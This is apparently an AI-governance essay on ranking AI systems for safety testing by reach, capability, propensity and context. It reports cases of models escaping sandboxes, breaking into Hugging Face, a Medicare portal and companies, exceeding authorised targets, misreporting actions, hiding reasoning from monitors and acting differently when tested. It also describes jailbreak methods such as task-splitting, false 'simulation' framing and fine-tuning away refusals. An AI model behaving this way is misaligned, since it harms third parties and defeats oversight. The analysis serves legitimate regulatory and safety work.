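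A determined attacker will also try more than once. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm, spent about 74 hours trying to make Fable 5.1 reproduce known exploits. It found no universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that gets past the safeguards on many tasks, and got no complete exploit from Fable alone. The testers had more success when they split a task into innocent-looking pieces and hid the overall aim. In four sessions they produced a working exploit, but a weaker model supplied the crucial steps. Anthropic expects weaker models could have done about as well unaided, but does not report testing this.

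If jailbreaks turn up at random, finding none in 74 hours of testing is compatible with a rate as high as one every 25 hours. Before Fable 5 was released in June, more than 1,000 hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak. Yet later that month a jailbreak technique led the US government to impose export controls on it. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocks that technique over 99% of the time. A ranker should therefore consider how quickly a developer can repair a safeguard, as well as how well the safeguard performed before release.

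Safeguards can loosen too. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and says the protection is just as robust, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The claim may well be true, since the older classifiers blocked a lot of harmless work. Repeating the earlier attacks on the new version would provide better evidence than the company's assurance.

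### Security of the weights

Anyone who stole Fable 5.1's weights would also have Mythos 5.1's, because they are the same. The classifiers, account checks and monitoring would stay behind on Anthropic's computers. If q is the chance of theft, the risk of a closed model is roughly:

**Risk = (1 − q) × risk with safeguards + q × risk without safeguards**

Suppose safeguards cut a model's risk from 100 units to 1, but there is a 5% chance that someone steals the model and runs it without them. The expected risk is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100, or about 6 units, and 5 of those come from possible theft. Improving the classifiers could remove less than 1 unit, while halving the chance of theft would remove about 2.5.

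Anthropic lists controls against weight theft among its protections for models that might help people make known chemical or biological weapons. A ranker can start with a list like this, then ask which level of security an outside team has tested. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) describes five levels, from stopping amateurs to withstanding the most capable states. The tested level matters most for the models that a state would most want to steal.

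### Propensity and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan in September. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says the model showed more deception than its predecessor and sometimes failed to accurately disclose what it had done. It also went ahead without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at completing complex tasks.

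OpenAI withheld the model that came between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra because of how it behaved. The model's capability alone would not have led to this decision, since OpenAI released the other two despite rating them Critical in cybersecurity.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. Training an agent to give up less easily helps it finish more work, but may also lead it to treat a missing permission as another obstacle.

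*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports Jain's statement that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. If the company kept using GPT-6.1 Astra internally, shelving the release would have protected customers but not outsiders whose systems the model could reach, and the model would still need an entry in a ranking of internal deployments.

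Propensity is hard to measure because tests of the same model can give conflicting results. In OpenAI's tests without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol often went beyond its authorised target, while GPT-6 Astra never did. AISI's simulations ranked the two models in the opposite order. Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that others install, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Astra sometimes continued even after instructions had explicitly ruled out any target not listed.

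AISI also ran its tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, so the safeguards don't explain the difference. The scenarios were different, and AISI's figure counts completed attacks, which require skill as well as willingness. If Sol often tried and failed, its 6.3% would understate how often it attempted attacks. Rankers should ask for separate figures for attempts and completions. Until someone explains the disagreement, they should not treat OpenAI's 0% as Astra's propensity in general.

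Anthropic's results show that propensity can fall while capability rises. The company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a model away from other systems. Models could solve most of the tasks only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 also found 14.4% more software flaws than Mythos 5.1 on Anthropic's own test, according to Mediasat.

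The improvement is far too large to be chance, but some of it may not carry over to real work. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict. Logs from ordinary use are better evidence here, provided the monitoring would catch the behaviour in question.

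### Is safety a property of the model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that nobody can judge a model safe or unsafe apart from its context. Their main example is phishing. An email that persuades someone to click a link can look like honest marketing, because the harm lies in where the link leads. A model asked to write the email does not have that information. It would be useless for ordinary business if it refused every such request, but agreeing would sometimes help a criminal. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for instance in the filters that scan incoming email.

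Mediasat reports that in August 2026 hackers got the coding agent Cursor to attack seven companies by telling it that the break-in was only a simulation. The same commands would have been harmless in a real simulation. Trajectory Labs' method of splitting up tasks worked for a similar reason, since each piece was acceptable on its own.

The argument is weaker when nobody is misusing the model. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 ran in the same weakened sandbox, and one escaped about 13 times as often as the other. That difference comes from the models, even if the harm from an escape depends on what lies outside the sandbox. A ranking based only on context would miss it, although Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a model has no single level of safety.

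*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) recommends judging models by marginal risk, with existing tools as the baseline. An assessor names a specific threat, estimates the existing risk and the defences against it, looks for evidence that the model adds to the risk, and considers how easily defenders could adapt. The paper found that existing research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models.

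How much capability a model adds depends heavily on the baseline. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote a full exploit for an old version of Firefox in 98.0% of attempts, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5 and 52.4% for Opus 5. That is a gain of about 10 percentage points over Mythos 5 and 46 over Opus 5. For a criminal who couldn't use either of those two models without its safeguards, the right baseline is the best model that criminals can already run freely, which is probably an open-weight model.

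Marginal risk is the right measure for deciding whether to release a model, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally useful one is already available. It is less suitable for deciding which systems to monitor, because the rise in total risk that Ziosi and colleagues warn about can go unnoticed when each addition is small.

### Scoring open-weight models

The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a developer can't keep a model in its safe context once other people have the weights. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, or steals a closed one, chooses the users, the tools and the setting. Capability then sets the upper limit on what the model can contribute to an attack. Explaining the delay of an open-weight release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back," according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms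 Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*.

A model's trained refusals are part of its weights, so anyone who copies the weights gets them too, but they are easy to remove. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200 by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new examples. The model kept its general abilities. Developers may have made refusals harder to remove since then, but a ranker should not assume so until someone has seriously tried to remove them.

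Before testing an open-weight model, evaluators should fine-tune it to stop it refusing, then give it good tools and a generous budget. If it completes 5% of harmful tasks as released and 40% after fine-tuning, its score is 40%. The 5% figure is still useful for estimating accidental harm to ordinary users, most of whom will never alter the model. Evaluators should also update the score when better tools appear, because the developer can't withdraw the copies people already have.

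A high score does not by itself mean high risk. Some attackers can't afford the hardware to run a large model, and others may gain little over the open models they already have. Defences outside the model, such as patched software and DNA suppliers' checks on orders, still offer protection after an attacker downloads the weights.

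## How ranking by reach misses the most dangerous systems

An AI model with no users outside OpenAI broke into another company's servers in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls it Internal Model 1, a research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol that the company never intended to release. OpenAI was testing it on difficult hacking tasks with fewer safeguards than its public products have, and the people in charge believed it had no internet access. Agents running the model got online anyway, shared what they learned with one another, and looked for answers to the tasks at Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials for the company's messaging system and a limited amount of private data.

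A ranking by monthly users would have put Internal Model 1 at the bottom. Dangerous systems can have few users, or few that anyone can count, for several reasons, some much better supported by evidence than others.

### Models that only the developer uses

Developers use a new model themselves before they sell it. Mehta (2026) points out in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that these internal deployments often involve the most capable versions, and that models which never reach the market largely escape formal regulation. For weeks or months, the strongest model in existence may have at most a few thousand users, all employed by one company, while public user counts cover the previous generation of models.

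Internal use can also be riskier per task than public use. OpenAI deliberately kept the safeguards low to measure what its models could do. Some of the tasks may also have had no solution. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board came from this unsolved group. Agents that couldn't finish by legitimate methods kept trying other methods. Few customers would pay for an agent to spend days on an impossible break-in with its safeguards off, so the behaviour of a public product is a poor guide to how a similar model will behave in its developer's tests.

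Someone ranking OpenAI's systems by the behaviour in its logs could have moved its new research models up the list six weeks before the break-in. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, during training, and another reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage in early July did not realise what it meant.

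It is harder to tell whether other unreleased models are as troublesome. Axios reported on 24 November that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were worried about their companies' next models. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* says the sources described internal models that hid how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Portfolio's *Saját fejlesztőik is aggódnak az új AI-modellek miatt* (2026) notes that the report contains no comparable measurements and that many of its claims come from anonymous people. The accounts are a good reason to ask developers for a list of their internal models, but not to assume that every model on it is dangerous, since many are probably small experiments.

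### Restricted release and the selection effect

Some models have few users because their developers think they are dangerous. According to Fortune (2026), when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it called the model "strikingly capable" at hacking and said it could release the model only to a small group of trusted organisations. That group had about 50 members until June. In AISI's simulated network attack, Mythos Preview beat Claude Opus 4.6, which was open to anyone and had far more users.

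Ranking AI systems by reach can miss the most dangerous ones because of a selection effect. A developer assesses a model's danger before deciding how many people may use it, so the user count partly reflects that assessment. Similarly, hospitals isolate their most infectious patients, so a ranking by number of contacts would list those patients as the safest on the ward.

Reach and danger may well rise together until developers start to restrict access, because a better model attracts more customers and can also do more harm. The eight models in the next table are invented. The danger score is for the model without safeguards, and developers restrict every model that scores above 70. They offer G only to vetted organisations and keep H inside the company.

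| Model | Danger (0–100) | Users if open to all | Actual users | Rank by danger | Rank by reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 million | 1 million | 8 | 6 |
| B | 20 | 3 million | 3 million | 7 | 5 |
| C | 30 | 10 million | 10 million | 6 | 4 |
| D | 40 | 30 million | 30 million | 5 | 3 |
| E | 50 | 80 million | 80 million | 4 | 2 |
| F | 60 | 200 million | 200 million | 3 | 1 |
| G | 80 | 400 million | 20,000 | 2 | 7 |
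| H | 95 | 600 million | 500 | 1 | 8 |

As danger increases, the number of users rises from model A to F, then falls from F to H. Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 as Kendall's tau does, is 1 for A to F, −1 for F to H, and −0.17 for all eight models. Reach and danger are closely related in both parts of the range, but the figure for all eight models alone could make them look almost unrelated.

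Someone ranking by reach, with time to test only three models, would pick F, E and D and miss the two most dangerous. If the developers had restricted nothing, ranking by reach would have given the right order. So reach is least reliable as a measure of danger when developers are careful.

Some models can have both high reach and high capability. When OpenAI released its two Critical-rated Astra models, for example, it relied on safeguards more than on a short list of customers. But ranking by reach still misses the most dangerous systems when we rank deployments, because the version with fewer safeguards has few users. Claude Mythos 5.1 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5.1 and fewer users.

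GPT-6.1 Astra is a much better example of the selection effect than Internal Model 1, because OpenAI shelved Astra over its behaviour in tests. OpenAI had planned Internal Model 1 as a research model from the start and did not hold it back over its danger, so it is not an example of the effect.

Low reach is not a sign of danger by itself, because most systems with few users are simply unpopular. If 1,000 models have fewer than 1,000 users each, and developers have restricted five of them because of what they can do, a model picked at random has only a 1 in 200 chance of being one of the five. The ranker therefore has to ask why a system has few users. It may be new, expensive or not very good. If the developer is restricting it for safety reasons, it belongs near the top of the list for testing.

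### Open-weight models and the four-month lag

An open-weight model may have many users whom nobody can count. Röttger and colleagues leave out people who run a model privately, which is sensible for slow harms such as political bias, but not for harms that need only one determined user.

A count of users can miss the people on 4chan who make sexual images of strangers on request. Open-weight image generators such as Stable Diffusion can run on a home computer, so no provider has a record of the prompts. The harm to the person in the picture also doesn't depend on how many other people use the software.

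Open-weight models also limit how long it is useful to restrict a closed model. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. After about that time, a similar ability is available in a form that no developer can restrict or withdraw.

The lag varies by skill, and for GLM-5.2 it ranged from four to almost seven months in AISI's hacking tests. If cyber time horizons double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a model four months behind the leader can handle tasks about 55% as long, and a model seven months behind can handle tasks about 36% as long. This puts an attacker using the weaker model at a real but fairly small disadvantage.

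User numbers grow too slowly to give much warning in that time. Suppose a closed model starts with 1,000 users and the number doubles every month. When an open model catches up four months later, the closed model has 16,000 users. It passes 10 million in its fourteenth month. A regulator who waited until then to test the closed model would discover its capabilities about nine months after the public could download a similar one.

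If a lag of four to seven months also applies to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, an open model with similar hacking skills would arrive between January and April 2027. OpenAI writes in its account of the Hugging Face incident that many outside models, including open ones, "will soon reach comparable capabilities". The company has some interest in saying so, because it makes the accident look less like a failure peculiar to OpenAI, but the lag estimates support the claim.

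After an open model matches a closed one on a test, attackers still have to hear about the open model, find hardware that can run it and learn to use it well. Wide misuse would therefore probably begin some time after the open model catches up, unless someone stole the closed model's weights first.

### Specialist tools with few users

Biological design models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and scientists use them to propose new proteins or genetic sequences. Most people have no use for them, so a successful one may have only a few thousand users.

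Estimating the danger by assuming that some small share of users is malicious can understate it, because a trained attacker who needs the tool can seek it out, particularly if anyone may download it. If a design model has 2,000 users and one person in 10 million wants to cause an outbreak, the expected number of attackers among the users is 0.0002, but only if attackers are no more likely than anyone else to use the model.

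A better estimate starts with the number of potential attackers and their chances of success. Suppose 20 people in the world have both the training and the intent to carry out an attack, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding in a given year. If a design model raises that chance to one in 1,000, it adds 20 × 0.0009, or 0.018, expected successes a year, which is about one every 56 years. A chatbot that raised the chance to only two in 10,000 would add 0.002, a ninth as much, however many millions of people used it for harmless purposes. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the size of the user base can be nearly irrelevant.

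The evidence for this kind of misranking is the weakest. None of the incidents described below involved a specialist biological tool. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues tested beginners with general language models, so it cannot show whether a design model would help an expert. The added risk depends largely on whether the tool helps with the step that now stops trained people. If that step is laboratory work, better designs may hardly change their chance of success. Evaluators should therefore give specialist tools an early, inexpensive test, but should not automatically rank them high.

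### The incidents of 2026

Evidence on internal and restricted models is much stronger, because several developers have disclosed that their models got into real systems. In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

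After OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, about one in 23,500, a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* describes a similar case in May, in which Google's Gemini model got into three companies' systems.

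| Target | Model and release status | Outside users at the time | Harm | Event | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Internal Model 1 (OpenAI), internal only | None | Agents ran code on dozens of servers and took limited private data | 11–13 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Hugging Face | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI), apparently public | Unknown | Agents copied some private test data to a public page | July | OpenAI's role on 21 July |
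| Medicare statistics portal | Unnamed OpenAI agent, unreleased | None | The agent read non-public statistics and file names | 18 June | 24 September |
| One company | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic), for general release | Unknown | The model took credentials and reached several hundred rows of company data | April or later | 30 July |
| A security company and others | Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic), restricted | Unknown, at most vetted users | Malicious software ran on 15 systems, and the model stole one company's credentials | April or later | 30 July |
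| One company | Anthropic research model, internal only | None | The model broke into an online application | April or later | 30 July |
| Three companies | Gemini (Google), version and status unknown | Unknown | The model entered protected systems, and Google says it did no harm | May | 18 September |

At least one of these models had already been released, which weakens the case against ranking by reach. OpenAI's first statement, in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable" pre-release model, which implies that Sol was already on sale. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes only one of Anthropic's three models, the research model, as not intended for general release. Anthropic doesn't give a date for each incident, so Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 may or may not have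 been released at the time.

The clear examples of models with no outside users are therefore Internal Model 1, the agent in the Medicare case and Anthropic's research model. Anthropic considers the Opus 4.7 incident the most serious of its three. Opus 4.7 was probably the most widely used of the models involved, so a ranking by reach would have put it fairly high.

Ranking deployments by reach, rather than models, gives a different result, because the deployment that caused the harm had no outside users, even if the model had millions. Anthropic tested Opus 4.7 in a setup no customer could use, without the misuse filters and monitoring that protect its public products. It says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour, so a regulator who noticed the model's popularity and tested the public version might have found nothing wrong.

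The incidents are better evidence against ranking by reach than for ranking by capability. Hugging Face's attackers found previously unknown flaws, which requires exceptional skill. But Anthropic's models got in through weak passwords and other basic mistakes, and Gemini guessed a password in one case. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian inquiry that the breaches there were "not super sophisticated", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Many weaker models could probably have done the same. Anthropic's and Google's tests were dangerous mainly because of deployment context, since the models had instructions to break into something and an internet connection that nobody had meant to give them.

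The Anthropic and Google cases also don't independently confirm each other, because the same testing firm, Irregular, ran both sets of tests. Its spokesperson said the problem was the same one that had affected other AI companies. One firm's mistake created risks at several of the largest developers at once, yet a list of AI systems ranked by number of users would not include a testing firm.

#### How long disclosure took

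Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, five days after it began. It did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

The Medicare case took 98 days to become public. Information Age reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September. OpenAI used an address meant for tips from the public, and the agency's staff saw the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived.

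Anthropic acted quickly once it started looking. It identified the incidents on 24 July, began notifying the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. But the earliest break-ins had happened in April, and the two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed them.

Irregular told the affected developers about its test problems in late July, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*. Google confirmed the Gemini case on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported it. In ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google says it didn't announce the case because its safety checks had worked as intended. That may be true of the model, which stopped when it identified the companies as real, but it doesn't justify making outsiders wait to learn that the test itself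 had gone wrong.

These delays affect any ranking that relies on incident reports. By 1 July 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all broken into real systems, but none of these cases was on the public record. Reports arrived fastest when the victim noticed, and a victim is more likely to notice a large, noisy attack than a quiet one.

The known cases are probably a small part of the total. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report from September that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. Most may be trivial. Kwon said OpenAI was reviewing tests from as far back as November 2025, so more cases from the same period may come out.

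### Did having few users limit the damage?

Someone who prefers to rank by reach could reply that the damage was small. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact of the Medicare incident "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Google says its model did no harm. Compared with the millions of sexualised images that Grok produced in nine days, these incidents are a weak argument for moving testers away from popular products. They could add that limited damage is to be expected from a model without users, because it has nobody to mislead or upset.

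This reply is right about the harm so far, but it underestimates how far an unreleased system can reach once agents have access to a network. Anthropic's research model had no outside users, but it scanned roughly 9,000 targets on the internet before it broke into one company. The software that Mythos 5 published was online for about an hour, and 15 systems ran it, including one belonging to a security company the model had not targeted.

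An agent on the internet can contact people who have never heard of it, and user counts don't include them. CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* describes an AI model that used fake identities to try to persuade real people to approve malicious code.

Someone who defends ranking by reach could accept this and count the systems a model can affect instead of its users. This is a better measure, but unlike the number of users, the ranker can't look it up in company records. It depends on whether the barriers around the model will hold, which depends partly on how good the model is at getting past them. So the ranker needs to know something about capability to estimate reach.

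Mehta deals with the same problem in a proposed measure called Effective Compute-at-Risk:

**ECAR = C × A × R**

C is the model's effective training compute, A is its autonomy, and R is its reach, with A and R both on a scale from 0 to 1. Reach is the share of other systems and users that the model could affect if it were misaligned. Mehta notes that a very capable model in a perfectly sealed environment would score close to zero, because R would be close to zero. The proposal therefore sets a small minimum R for models above a certain level of capability.

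The size of that minimum can change the ranking. In an invented example, a popular assistant with C = 20, A = 0.5 and R = 1 scores 10, and a much stronger model in a sealed test environment, with C = 100, A = 0.9 and R = 0.001, scores 0.09. A minimum R of 0.05 raises the stronger model's score to 4.5, still below the assistant's, while a minimum of 0.2 raises it to 18, above the assistant's. The minimum should reflect how often sealed test environments have failed. OpenAI's test environments failed repeatedly between May and July, so an R close to zero would have been wrong for Internal Model 1 well before it got into Hugging Face.

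The small amount of damage is also weak evidence about the worst case. The incidents in the table include break-ins at about eight organisations, and none of the break-ins became a disaster. If each had independently had the same chance of becoming one, eight break-ins without a disaster would be compatible with a chance as high as 31%. The true figure is surely much lower. If all the tens of thousands of episodes under investigation were comparable, and none had become a disaster, the upper limit would fall below one in 3,000. But nobody outside the companies knows how comparable they are.

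Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, warns in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* that similar events could easily happen in financial markets. He gives no probability, and one can't be derived from the 2026 incidents, but they do suggest that the damage depends heavily on the agents' goals. At Hugging Face the agents were trying to get the answers to a test, and according to OpenAI this did not improve their scores. With the same access, an attacker who wanted to destroy data or put malicious code into popular models could have done far more harm, even though Internal Model 1 had no outside users.

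## Combining the measures into one ranking

A regulator who measures the reach, capability and deployment context of fifty systems will get a different ranking from each measure. The regulator can combine the measures by multiplying them together, or by placing each system in the highest tier that any one measure indicates. A third method, which takes far more work, is to estimate the harm from each pathway and add up the results.

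### Multiplying the measures

Mehta's Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) multiplies a model's training compute by its autonomy (how independently it acts) and its reach (how much it could affect). Mehta borrows this weighting from banking regulation, which requires banks to hold capital in proportion to their risk-weighted assets, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one. ECAR is meant for systems that developers use internally, and a high score brings more testing, more audits and tighter controls.

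A score of 1 for autonomy stands for the most agentic system in the industry so far, with unrestricted tools, long-running tasks and broad network access. For reach, 1 stands for the most widely deployed model. Mehta works through an invented research agent called Model X:

| Factor | Best estimate | Range | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | None | The company disclosed it |
| Autonomy | 0.70 | 0.55–0.85 | Many tools, memory and long tasks, but no right to deploy code by itself |
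| Reach | 0.15 | 0.10–0.25 | About 400 users, but the agent writes to a code pipeline that feeds production systems |

The best estimate and the cautious estimate, which uses the top of both ranges, are:

- 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵
- 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 = 6.4 × 10²⁵

Mehta starts the top tier at 5 × 10²⁵, purely as an illustration. The best estimate for Model X is below this line, but the cautious estimate is above it. Mehta uses the cautious estimate, so Model X gets the strictest controls. This gives companies a reason to disclose more, because disclosing less widens the ranges and raises the score.

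Reach appears to matter more to Model X's place in the top tier than the company's partial disclosure of the agent's tools, which is Mehta's explanation. If the company proved that autonomy was exactly 0.70, the cautious score would still be 5.25 × 10²⁵, just over the top-tier threshold. Proof that reach was exactly 0.15 would bring the score down to 3.8 × 10²⁵, even with autonomy at 0.85. An assessor who can ask the company only one question should therefore ask about the pipeline.

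The figure for reach is also the hardest to defend. The agent's 400 users equal 0.0000005 of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users. Mehta uses 0.15, which is 300,000 times as high, because the agent's code can end up in other software. Some increase is clearly right, but another assessor of the same pipeline could reasonably have chosen 0.05 or 0.4. Mehta proposes standard tables that would lead any trained assessor to the same figure and make scores harder to game, but leaves them to future work.

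Because autonomy and reach are measured relative to the industry's leaders, a system's score can also fall without any change to the system. If a rival built an agent twice as autonomous as the current leader, Model X's autonomy would drop from 0.70 to 0.35 and its ECAR would halve. The order of systems scored on the same day would stay the same, but Model X would drop out of the top tier unless the regulator lowered that tier's threshold.

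ECAR excludes testing and behaviour, which Mehta measures separately. Cumulative Red-Team Hours counts the hours that experts spend attacking a model, giving less weight to testers who lack independence or full access. Model X's 1,680 hours count as 588, mainly because the company's own staff did 1,200 of them and each of those counts as 0.3 of an hour. The Alignment Robustness Score measures how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure, and Model X scores 0.62 out of 1. Both results fall short of Mehta's illustrative minimums of 1,000 hours and 0.75.

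Mehta adds to the required controls for each shortfall instead of multiplying these results into ECAR, so a good result on one measure can't cancel a bad result on another. One control suspends the agent's access to the pipeline. If that reduced the agent's reach to 0.05 (an invented figure), even the cautious ECAR would fall to about 1.3 × 10²⁵. Multiplying is useful here because it shows which change would reduce the score most.

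### Five invented systems

Multiplying works less well for comparing very different systems. The next table scores the capability of five invented systems from 0 to 1 instead of using compute, which is a poor guide to capability. The last column applies Mehta's minimum reach for very capable models. Mehta doesn't say how large the minimum should be, so the table uses 0.05 for any system with a capability score of at least 0.8.

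| System | Capability | Autonomy | Reach | Product | Product with minimum reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-market chatbot | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Open-weight model | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| Restricted cyber model | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Internal agent | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.018 | 0.045 |
| Companion app | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.009 | 0.009 |

The chatbot scores almost 12 times as high as the internal agent, although the agent is more capable and three times as autonomous. Reach largely determines the order, even though multiplying the three measures may seem to count them equally. This happens because reach varies most. The highest reach is 50 times the lowest, compared with nine times for autonomy and about three times for capability.

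The minimum reach of 0.05 moves the internal agent past the restricted cyber model into third place. The agent would rank first only if the minimum were above 0.233 (0.21 ÷ 0.9). The agent, which only one company's staff can use, would then count as having almost a quarter of the chatbot's reach. A minimum that high would also replace the measured reach of the open-weight model and the cyber model, so only capability and autonomy would separate the three strongest systems.

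A minimum also makes the score jump at the capability threshold. A sealed model with capability 0.79, autonomy 0.9 and reach 0.01 scores 0.007. If a retest raised its capability to 0.80, its score would be 0.036, about five times as high.

The choice of scale can matter just as much. On the 0–1 scale, the agent's capability is only 1.4 times the chatbot's. Suppose the agent took ten times as much compute to train, and the ranker measured capability by compute instead, giving the chatbot 1 and the agent 10. With the same minimum reach of 0.05, the chatbot would score 0.3 and the agent 0.45, which would reverse their order without any new information about either system.

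Safeguards could change the order too. *Belief at Risk* (2026), which proposes a measure of the risk from AI agents, adjusts for them like this:

**Residual risk = (1 − κ) × risk before safeguards**

Here κ (kappa) is the share of the risk that safeguards remove. Suppose the chatbot's safeguards remove 80% of its risk, while the open-weight model's remove none because users can strip them out. The chatbot's score then falls from 0.21 to 0.042, and the open-weight model ranks first with 0.096. The open-weight model would rank first whenever the chatbot's safeguards removed more than 54% of its risk.

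But safeguards rarely reduce every risk by the same share. A filter for hacking requests may block most of the help the chatbot could give to criminals but do nothing about its bad medical advice. Anyone ranking systems with κ therefore needs a separate figure for each pathway, and estimating those figures is much of the work of modelling the pathways.

### Taking the highest tier on any measure

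Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, sort systems into three tiers that determine who should have access, instead of multiplying the measures. Tier 1 is for learning, and anyone may use it anonymously. Tier 2 is for research and development, and its users must register and pass other checks, which tighten as capability rises. Tier 3 is for frontier systems. Only vetted organisations may use these, and records are kept of what those organisations do.

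A system gets a tier on each of four measures, and the highest one counts:

**Tier = max(capability, autonomy, domain, usage and safety)**

For capability, Toh and Jain give dangerous-capability tests the most weight when deciding between Tiers 2 and 3. A large amount of training compute can raise a system's tier, but a small amount can't lower it. Autonomy has five levels, from a system that only answers prompts to one that can acquire resources, start other agents or change its own deployment. The domain measure raises the tier of systems used in fields such as aviation, finance and critical infrastructure.

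The usage and safety measure starts with the developer's stated purpose for the system. This purpose can raise the system's tier but never lower it, so calling a powerful agent an educational tool doesn't move it to Tier 1. If the developer hasn't shown that the system is safe enough for its tier, a regulator can provisionally place it one tier higher.

The main argument for this rule is that one dangerous property can cause serious harm, and an average can hide it. *DeepSight* (2026) scored 14 models on nine kinds of frontier risk, with higher scores for safer behaviour. Kimi-K2-Thinking had the best overall score but the worst score on manipulation. GLM-4.5-Air came last overall but had the top score on one of the nine risks.

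The drawback is that systems can tie. For example, scores below 0.4 could be Tier 1, scores from 0.4 to just under 0.8 Tier 2, and scores of 0.8 or higher Tier 3. These cut-offs are invented, since Toh and Jain describe the tiers in words.

| System | Tier for capability | Tier for autonomy | Highest tier | Highest tier if reach also counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-market chatbot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
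| Open-weight model | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Restricted cyber model | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Internal agent | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Companion app | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three systems tie in Tier 3 on capability and autonomy alone. Toh and Jain do not include reach as a measure, but they list "mass communication at scale" among the high-consequence domains. A chatbot with a billion users could well fit that description, and then four of the five systems would tie. An evaluator with time to test only one of them would have no guidance on which to choose.

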